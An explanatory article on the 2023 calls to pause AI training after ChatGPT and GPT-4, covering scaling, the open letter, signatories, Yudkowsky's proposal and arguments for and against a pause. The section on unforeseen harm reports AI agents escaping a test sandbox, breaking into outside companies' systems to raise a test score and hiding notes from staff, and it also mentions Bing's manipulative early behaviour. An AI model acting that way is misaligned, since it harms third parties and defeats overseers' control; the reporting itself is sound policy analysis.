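# Calls for an AI pause, job-loss warnings and proposals to nationalise AI after ChatGPT and GPT-4

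## What was released in 2022 and 2023, and how the alarm spread

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in conversation. On 14 March 2023 it released GPT-4, a stronger model. The two releases set off a public argument, loudest in the United States, about whether companies should pause developing artificial intelligence (AI), whether AI would take people's jobs or might end humanity, and whether the state should own it. By the end of 2023 members of Congress had held hearings and closed-door forums on AI, and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on it.

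### Language models and training runs

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, and can then answer questions, write and code. They are a form of generative AI, which includes systems that produce text, images, sound or code. Training resembles autocomplete, as Bowman explained in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). The model takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After each guess, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, so that the actual next word would have had a higher probability. Recent models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

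A training run is the whole computation that produces a model. Researchers measure its size in computing operations, or compute. The biggest runs tend to produce frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

A raw model only continues text, and may well follow a question with another question, so developers train it further. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2022), people wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative machine-written replies from best to worst. The company trained a scoring model on those rankings and adjusted the chatbot towards replies that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It seems to change how a model responds more than what it can do. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the raw model and the finished one did equally well, on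 average, on multiple-choice exam questions. That helps explain why people who worried about stronger AI wanted to stop training runs and said less about chatbots.

Much of the progress before 2022 came from larger training runs. Bowman compared three OpenAI models that hardly differ in design. The first GPT (2018) could label text but not write coherently. GPT-2 (2019) wrote passable prose, and GPT-3 (2020) was useful across a wide range of language tasks. Training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much compute as training the first GPT.

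Developers can predict one result of a larger training run, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. OpenAI's engineers used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. Because b is negative, each further gain takes more compute than the last. The engineers fitted the curve to models trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after GPT-4's run began, accurately forecast its final loss.

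The loss curve is a poor guide to whether a model can do arithmetic or write working code. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Arithmetic is the paper's clearest example. On short sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The largest GPT-3 also did no better than chance on a test of what a word means in context, and its developers suspected a flaw in the design. Google's PaLM later passed the test with about eight times the compute and without the redesign they had suggested. Bowman describes companies that pay for larger training runs as "buying a mystery box", and adds that researchers discovered GPT-3's ability to reason through a problem step by step only months after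 its public release.

Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, that the choice of score creates them. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and one that gets each digit right nine times in ten will score 59%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can produce a jump in the score. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks the loss was improving at scales where the ordinary score was still near chance. But they had also noted that jumps appear on tests that only require choosing among answers, and that the loss did not let them predict the scale at which a skill would appear. This last point matters most for the 2023 debate, because a skill that grows smoothly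 but unnoticed still surprises whoever has to decide on a release. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had described the same combination of predictable loss and unpredictable skills to policymakers nine months before ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do

OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, so it was not a great leap in underlying ability. The new features were that anyone could use it for free by typing, and that it could hold a conversation, including answering follow-up questions and objecting to false premises. OpenAI gave the example of a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. Its earlier InstructGPT model cheerfully described the visit, while ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding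 but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

OpenAI expected little interest in ChatGPT. According to an account that Willison (2023) excerpted, some employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. Later figures are less certain. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS, based on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, of 100 million monthly users in January. That February, Willison (2023) put more trust in a *New York Times* figure of more than 30 million users after two months, which came from two people with knowledge of the numbers.

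OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long list of exam results. The model accepted images as well as text, though at first the public could use only text input. On a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in many US states, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. OpenAI placed that score around the top 10% of test takers, and GPT-3.5's around the bottom 10%. On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On a college-level English literature exam it scored 2 out of 5, the same as GPT-3.5.

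GPT-4's best-known exam result, a bar exam score in the top 10%, overstated its performance. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* shows that this figure fits only the February sitting, which draws mostly people who failed in July. Against first-time candidates, GPT-4 is estimated to have scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and about the 42nd on the essays. On the same basis, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile, so the improvement was still very large.

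Large language models (LLMs) also improved faster than experts expected. Bowman cites a competition from summer 2021 in which professional forecasters, who had access to experts and could win cash prizes, predicted LLM performance on two tasks for each of the next four years. Results in summer 2022 passed the consensus forecast for 2024. GPT-4 then passed the forecast for 2025 on the one task for which OpenAI had published a result.

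OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety. An open letter dated 22 March asked laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4", but because of this secrecy outsiders had no published figure for checking whether laboratories complied.

### The race between companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by competitors, according to the *New York Times* story that Willison quoted. In December 2022, SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a report that Google saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that somebody else had used the phrase, but Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny the code red had happened.

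Google responded with Bard, a chatbot that Pichai announced on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). Only selected testers could use it. The next day Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, launched a new version of its Bing search engine, using an OpenAI model that it advertised as "more powerful than ChatGPT". "A race starts today," said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Michigan Public (2023). By April Samsung was reportedly thinking of replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, with a contract worth $3 billion a year at stake.

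The rapid releases caused obvious problems. Early versions of the Bing chatbot behaved in ways that Bowman describes as bizarre and manipulative, although Microsoft had tested the system extensively. LLaMA, a model from Facebook's owner Meta, leaked onto file-sharing networks within days of its release, according to *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), a newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the March letter. Even a company that disliked the pace had little reason to slow down alone. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the companies feared "a winner-take-all competition". The lead has since changed hands, and Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over Google in December 2025.

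### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Newspapers report a "code red" at Google |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing |
| 8 March 2023 | A House Oversight subcommittee and the Senate Homeland Security Committee each hold a hearing on AI |
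| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 17 March 2023 | Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania post an estimate of how many US workers' tasks LLMs could affect |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asks for a six-month pause |
| 26 March 2023 | Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs publish the figure of 300 million jobs exposed to automation |
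| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction |
| 21 June 2023 | Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, presents a framework for AI legislation |
| 25 July 2023 | The same Judiciary subcommittee holds a hearing on principles for regulating AI |
| 20 August 2023 | *Politico Magazine* publishes an essay by Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, in favour of nationalising AI |
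| 13 September 2023 | Schumer opens the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators with executives, researchers and advocates |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 6 December 2023 | Senators hold the last two Insight Forums |

Congress held two hearings before GPT-4 and either open letter came out, so some members were already interested. The letters quickly widened the audience. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on 29 March that the pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures. The institute counted over 30,000 two days later and over 50,000 within two months.

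### Four claims that come apart

Coverage of these events tended to run four claims together:

- Companies should stop training models above a stated level for a time, or governments should make them stop.
- AI will do so much of the work people now do for pay that many will lose their jobs or never get hired.
- AI might cause human extinction.
- The state should take ownership of AI companies, their models or their computing facilities.

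The claims about jobs and extinction are forecasts, and they support the proposals to pause or nationalise AI only when combined with further premises.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories of the pause letter, and 37 replied. Most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears, and almost none had much hope of an actual six-month halt. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that some people supported a pause without expecting catastrophe. Other combinations of views are possible. An economist can expect mass job losses and want retraining and better unemployment insurance, but no pause in training runs. Someone who takes extinction seriously may still oppose a pause, for fear that less careful developers would catch up, and may trust a government with the technology even less than a company.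 A socialist can want AI in public hands because of who gets the profits, while dismissing forecasts of both mass job losses and extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejected both forecasts but did not conclude that AI should be publicly owned. In Kahn's report, he said the real danger was that LLMs with internet access could make mistakes that cost individual people money or injure them.

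### How Congress takes up a new subject

Congress consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate. Most of its work happens in committees, each covering its own field, and AI fell under many of them. The New England Council's *AI Research Report* (2023), a business association's guide to the year's activity, lists hearings before the Senate's energy committee as well as the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. At a hearing, members question witnesses, usually in public, which can put a subject on the agenda but does not change the law.

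A bill is a proposed law. It normally goes first to a committee, which may amend it or take no action on it. It becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto). Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end lapses. Before they have a bill, members sometimes publish a framework, which is a statement of aims with no legal force. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote, but it can use only powers that the Constitution or existing law already gives the president, and a later president can revoke it.

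Most bills on any subject fail, so the number introduced is a better measure of interest in AI than of results. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, Harris (2023) counted at least 75 bills that focused on AI or had AI provisions in the Congress of 2021–22, six of which became law. By June 2023, members of the next Congress had introduced at least 40, none of which had become law.

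## What the pause letter asked for, and why people signed it

The Future of Life Institute's letter fits on two pages. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories had no part in the drafting. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute held it back while gathering signatures. Someone shared the text on social media too early, and Bengio and the institute held a press conference about it on 29 March.

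### What was to stop, and for how long

The letter called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, starting immediately. The pause covered only this training, so OpenAI could keep selling access to GPT-4, and anyone could keep building smaller models or studying existing ones. In practice, the request applied to the few companies that could afford such a training run.

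The pause had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The institute did not list those actors or mention any country, so it was unclear whether a halt by every American company would count if a Chinese one carried on. It also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. If companies did not agree quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", but the institute did not name a law that would let them do so.

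The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard, borrowed from criminal trials, is much stricter than the precedent cited in the letter's footnote, a principle of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A car can meet the OECD's standard even though some drivers will die in crashes. Developers could not predict which skills a larger model would have, so it is hard to see what evidence would have met the letter's standard.

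The letter also asked governments to set up AI regulators and a system of audits, track the most capable systems and the largest pools of computing power, require ways to tell real content from synthetic, make someone liable for harm that AI causes, fund safety research, and prepare institutions for economic and political disruption. The institute admitted in its FAQs that this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped the pause would create the political will to do it.

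The Future of Life Institute was also inconsistent about when the pause would end. The letter's "at least 6 months" suggests a fixed period that might be extended. Three weeks later, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described the request as a halt until laboratories had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A company could have met the first request by delaying a product, but the second might have stopped its work for years.

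To show that a halt was possible, the letter lists activities that society has already restrained, including human cloning, changes to the human germline (DNA that children inherit) and research that makes viruses more dangerous. The FAQs add the closest precedent for a voluntary pause. In the 1970s, biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and then resumed.

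### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

The letter included no measure of a model's power. Three were available: the number of parameters, the compute used in training, and test scores. These can rank models differently, because a small model trained on a lot of text may outperform a larger one trained on less. Test scores are also unknown until much of the training is over, which is too late for a rule about what to train. Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023).

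In its FAQs of 31 March, the institute described the scope of the pause in two ways. It first said the request was for a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which sounds like a reference to parameter count. Further down, it called compute a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

The April policy paper partly filled the gap by settling on compute, on the grounds that compute is fairly easy to measure and that only a few firms supply the advanced chips, but it set no threshold. The institute recommended that each country create an AI agency, along lines that the economist Anton Korinek had proposed, and let the agency decide which systems to regulate.

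The paper includes an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, Google's Minerva. If the limit were set at GPT-4's compute, every company except OpenAI could have made its largest training run several times bigger during the pause without breaking the terms. Competitors would have caught up while OpenAI could not train anything larger. A compute limit would also have allowed improvements that need little extra compute, such as the training on human feedback that turned a raw model into ChatGPT.

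On verification the institute was more specific. It wanted governments to:

- make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment
- monitor data centres
- require chip suppliers and cloud companies to know who their customers are
- regulate chips so that their built-in software could alert a regulator to an unauthorised training run.

These measures would make a pause much easier to check, but they needed new laws and in some cases new hardware. None could have been used to verify a pause that was supposed to begin in March 2023. The institute accepted that its programme might take longer than six months, and argued that a pause would meanwhile "hold the moving target still".

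### Several fears in one letter

The institute argued for a pause by asking whether to let machines spread propaganda on a huge scale, whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It added that "unelected tech leaders" must not make these decisions.

A reader could sign because of any one of the four concerns, but a halt to training larger models would not have addressed them equally. It would have most directly addressed loss of control, which is mainly a worry about systems that did not yet exist. It would have done little about propaganda or jobs in the short run, because GPT-4 would have stayed on sale and employers could have kept finding uses for it.

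The letter's first footnote mixes the fears in the same way. It cites an estimate by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers of how many workers' tasks LLMs could affect, several works on existential risk, and a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender objected to being grouped with the other works. According to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, she wrote that the risks in the 2021 paper had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" but about matters such as concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on. Gebru pointed out that the letter would pause systems stronger than GPT-4 without addressing the problems of GPT-4 itself.

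### Who signed, and how many

The best-known signatories included Bengio and Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute's list of prominent names includes three research scientists at Google's DeepMind. VICE reported that nobody from OpenAI signed. Some signatories had a stake in the competition to build AI. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea. Fortune noted that Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, by July.

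Published counts of the signatures differ widely, and they do not simply rise over time.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Fortune |
| End of March 2023 | more than 30,000 | VICE |
| 12 April 2023 | over 20,000 | Future of Life Institute, policy paper |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | The institute's PDF of the letter |
| May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
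| 21 September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute, six-month statement |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Copy of the letter's web page |
| Later in 2026 | 31,810 | The letter's web page |

The figures probably differ because some count everyone who filled in the form and others count only the names that passed the Future of Life Institute's checks. At first almost anyone could add a name. The early list included false entries for Altman, Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the institute stopped displaying new names while it checked them. Anthony Aguirre, a senior officer of the institute, confirmed to Pirate Wires that a signature from Bill Gates was also fake. The institute now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review names before publication. The figure of 27,565 is therefore a safer guide to the letter's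 support in its first weeks than the often-cited 50,000.

### Why they signed

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, studied early signatories as coursework that spring. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed, 21 of them in interviews. Few of the contributors expected either a six-month pause or an apocalypse.

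Some signatories agreed with little of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, but expected the famous names on it to give it public impact.

Some signatories wanted to help developers who felt trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others hoped to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, did not expect a thousand signatures to change anything directly, but thought regulators could. Still others wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably, would have been happy with that even if the moratorium failed.

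Most of those interviewed worried about job losses, though they disagreed about how bad the losses would be. Reiner expected some occupations to disappear and many new ones to open up. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, doubted that society could retrain people fast enough, and feared that mass unemployment could end in violence. James Koppel, a software specialist, went further and thought any system stronger than GPT-4 was too dangerous to build. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue powerful AI.

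Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample is biased. It leaves out everyone who refused to sign and over-represents MIT, where the institute's president, Max Tegmark, teaches. Many early signatories were experts whom the institute had approached personally, and they may have differed from the thousands who signed after reading the news. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than people who agreed with the letter. We therefore cannot infer from the study what share of all signatories feared extinction, though it does show that a signature is poor evidence of belief in either the pause or the catastrophe.

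Tegmark's own account fits the study. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said the main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, without being mocked as enemies of technology. Bengio took the pause more literally but thought it too short, telling the press conference, "Six months is not going to be enough" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023).

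This helps explain the letter's vagueness. An exact compute threshold and a named enforcer would have given companies something specific to accept or refuse, but each detail would have put off some signatories. Koppel saw the aim as getting as many people as possible on board "with some common ground". As a result, supporters could not point to any particular act that would count as compliance.

### Yudkowsky's alternative

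On 29 March TIME published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for some twenty years. He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but declined to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, did sign. The article's premise is that a smarter-than-human AI built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

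From that premise, a six-month pause would only postpone the disaster. Yudkowsky guessed that making such a system safe could take at least thirty years, half the time the field had taken to get from its beginnings to GPT-4. Researchers would also have to succeed at the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train models, and to track every GPU sold. He also wanted them to cap the compute allowed for any training run, and to lower the cap over time because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. Under a fixed cap, each improvement would allow a stronger model. The institute's April paper mentions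 this problem but does not solve it.

The most disputed passage concerns enforcement. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied two days later that the article proposed conventional attacks, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation by the other country. He also conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent for going further. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

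The letter and Yudkowsky's article appeared in the same week and both called for training to stop, but a person's support for one is weak evidence that they supported the other. The letter included almost no detail about enforcement, while Yudkowsky described it explicitly because a worldwide halt fails if a single country can ignore it.

### Pause, moratorium, ban and licence

People used several words for these proposals interchangeably. In its report of 29 March, Fortune called the same request a ban, a pause and a moratorium. Yudkowsky also called the letter's pause a "6-month moratorium". To see how the terms differ, suppose a company has planned a 100-day training run that will use twice GPT-4's compute. It is now day 40, so the run has used 0.8 times GPT-4's compute and will pass GPT-4's total on day 50.

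A **pause** is a temporary halt, which may be voluntary. A company that pauses training saves the half-trained model and later resumes from the same point, having lost time and the use of expensive chips. If the pause is voluntary, the company can refuse and no one can punish it. The letter's wording does not settle whether a company must stop immediately because its finished model would be stronger than GPT-4, or may continue until the model in training passes GPT-4.

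A **moratorium** is a pause ordered by the government, usually for a set time or until some condition is met. A company that continued would be breaking the law. The letter asked for a voluntary pause first and a moratorium if that failed.

A **ban** has no planned end. The company abandons the training run, and the half-trained model is useless to it unless lawmakers change their minds. Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium is in effect a ban. A ban is harder to distinguish from a pause when it comes with conditions for lifting it. One example is the institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which the Center for AI Safety describes as lasting until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

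**Licensing** need not stop every company, because a regulator gives or refuses permission to each one. What happens on day 40 depends on what the licence covers. If companies need a licence to train, the company in this example should have applied before day 1. Unless it has a licence, it must stop, even while a licensed competitor carries on. If companies need a licence only to release a model, it can finish all 100 days but must keep the model off the market until the regulator approves it.

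The institute supported both kinds at different times. Its April 2023 proposal to make computing power conditional on a risk assessment works much like a licence to train. That October, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to congressional leaders, asked for a regulator that would refuse deployment unless the developer could show that a system was safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks. (Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate in May.)

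The difference matters if a model can do harm before its release, for instance because thieves copy it or its developers lose control of it during testing. Tegmark had compared AI regulation to the approval of new medicines, and Albergotti put it to him that it may be too late by the time there is a finished system to test. Tegmark pointed to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses, where governments regulate the research as well as the product. He also expected safety standards to cause pauses of their own, since a company that could not yet meet them would have to wait. For the company in the example, that wait might begin on day 1 or day 100, and it could last much longer than six months.

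## The arguments for and against a pause, and what followed

The Future of Life Institute put much of its case for a pause in the form of questions. Written out as an argument, the case needs five premises:

1. Models more powerful than GPT-4 may do serious harm that nobody can foresee.
2. Learning to prevent that harm takes longer than competition between companies allows.
3. Companies, researchers and governments would use a pause to do that work.
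4. Every developer able to train such a model can be brought into the pause and checked.
5. A delay costs less than the harm it avoids.

Someone who rejects any one of these premises has reason to reject the argument, though perhaps not every kind of pause. The claim about unforeseen harm looked weak in 2023 but is much stronger now, while getting every developer to join a pause has become harder.

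### Unforeseen harm

Developers in 2023 could forecast a larger model's loss but not its skills. Critics could fairly answer that an unexpected skill can be harmless, as when a model learns to explain jokes. Companies later released models far stronger than GPT-4, and for three years nothing happened on the scale that the more worried signatories had feared.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident much closer to their fears. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into outside companies' systems to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had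 spent months leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

The incident supports a pause above some level of ability, but it also suggests that GPT-4 was the wrong level, since these agents came more than three years later. Supporters of the letter can reply that nobody knew where the danger would start, so the only safe course was to stop early. That reasoning would also have justified stopping at GPT-2 or GPT-3, and the institute gave no argument for choosing GPT-4.

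### Time, and what people would do with it

Halting work on stronger models would also halt some safety research, because nobody can test safeguards on a model that does not exist. This objection had limited force in 2023, because researchers had not solved the problems of existing models. Six months after the letter, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained in a statement to the Future of Life Institute that nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up.

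A better objection concerns timing. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, described an April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

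Even with those limits, the experiment suggests that a month of safety research now achieves more than it did in 2023, as long as a pause lets researchers keep using existing models. A commenter quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, similarly concluded that a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing, but six extra months now might decide the outcome. The same agents also speed up work on stronger models, so waiting for the ideal moment to pause is risky too.

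Nothing in the 2023 letter obliged companies to use the pause for safety. A company with idle chips could have improved its data, refined its model designs and prepared a bigger training run for when the pause ended.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. It had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause in development at that level. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after the two weeks. According to Forlini, the company improved the isolation of its test environments and set up automated monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the run. OpenAI expected the new controls to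 add about 20% to the compute needed for parts of its training.

So a company can use a pause for safety work, at least when a recent failure has shown it what to fix. OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in, so outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the work was good enough.

### Rivals and enforcement

Charles Jennings, the former AI executive who wanted to nationalise AI, dismissed the letter as "good theater, little else". In his 2023 essay, reprinted by Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, he argued that China would gain most if the United States froze its own AI development.

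The institute had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", so it was not quite proposing a freeze by American companies alone. That avoids Jennings's objection but makes the pause depend on an agreement with China that nobody was negotiating. The objection has since grown stronger. Axios reported that by July 2026 Chinese developers' open-weight models were closing the gap. Anyone can download and run these models, and no company or government can recall them.

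Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a company does best if it continues while its rival stops, second best if both stop, third best if both continue, and worst if it stops alone. Each company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both continue even though both would have preferred to stop. Inspections don't help unless a company that continues also faces a penalty, because it still gains by continuing when it can see that its rival has stopped.

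The ranking is different for a company that believes an unchecked race could end in disaster for the winner too. It would rather stop together with its rival than win alone, and continues only because it expects the rival to continue. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In such a game, reliable inspections could be enough to get both companies to stop.

Some company heads talk as if they were playing the assurance game. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, quoted two of them in the findings of a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither man would have to act on his promise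 until the others stopped, so these statements are weak evidence of what either would do.

Anthropic explained why inspection is so hard. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, its chips have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continues may take the lead. The company cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can build a system of checks, but added that such systems took decades to develop. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

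The best reply is that frontier training needs so many chips, from so few suppliers, that the largest sites are hard to hide. But an inspector who found a site still wouldn't know whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding out would require something like the self-reporting chips the institute proposed.

Companies that try to coordinate without government may also violate antitrust law, a problem mentioned by Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes. If rival companies agree to hold back better products, a regulator may treat them as a cartel.

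### What a delay costs

In April 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun of Meta argued against the letter in an online discussion. They expected better models to help people in fields such as education and health care, and thought a halt to research would delay that help. LeCun accepted government regulation of products, but not of research and development.

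The letter would have left GPT-4 on sale, so the cost of a pause was the loss of six months' improvement. In the simplest terms, a pause is worth its cost if

Δp × H > C

where Δp is the amount by which the pause lowers the probability of a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people is 1%, and that a six-month pause would cut it to 0.9%. The pause then saves 8 million lives on average. If better AI would have prevented 1% of the world's deaths during those six months, the delay costs roughly 300,000 lives. On these numbers the pause is clearly worth it.

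Ng and LeCun would not accept the numbers, because they thought such a catastrophe far too unlikely to plan around. If Δp is close to zero, even a modest delay is a waste. Someone who does fear catastrophe could also oppose a pause if they thought it would raise the risk. If careless developers catch up during the pause and the chance rises to 1.1%, the same calculation gives 8 million lives lost, before counting the harm from the delay itself. For anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, the dispute is therefore mostly about whether a pause would lower it at all.

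One reason it might not is that chips and training methods keep improving while training is on hold. For example, if a company can afford to triple the compute of its largest run every six months, then without a pause it trains a model with three times GPT-4's compute and later one with nine times. If it pauses for a year but keeps accumulating chips, it may go straight to nine times, and researchers, regulators and the public would not get to learn from the model in between.

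A regulator could prevent the jump by limiting how much larger each new training run may be than the last. The letter proposed no such limit, which left the problem to whoever would write the rules afterwards. The jump caused by a pause might be smaller than the example suggests, since companies learn from each large model how to build the next and use the revenue to pay for it.

### The six months

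No major company announced that it was pausing. Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2, as Euronews (2023) noted at the end of the period. Neither model was clearly stronger than GPT-4, so releasing them did not break the letter's terms. Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with those terms, because it said in May that it was training a model called Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported.

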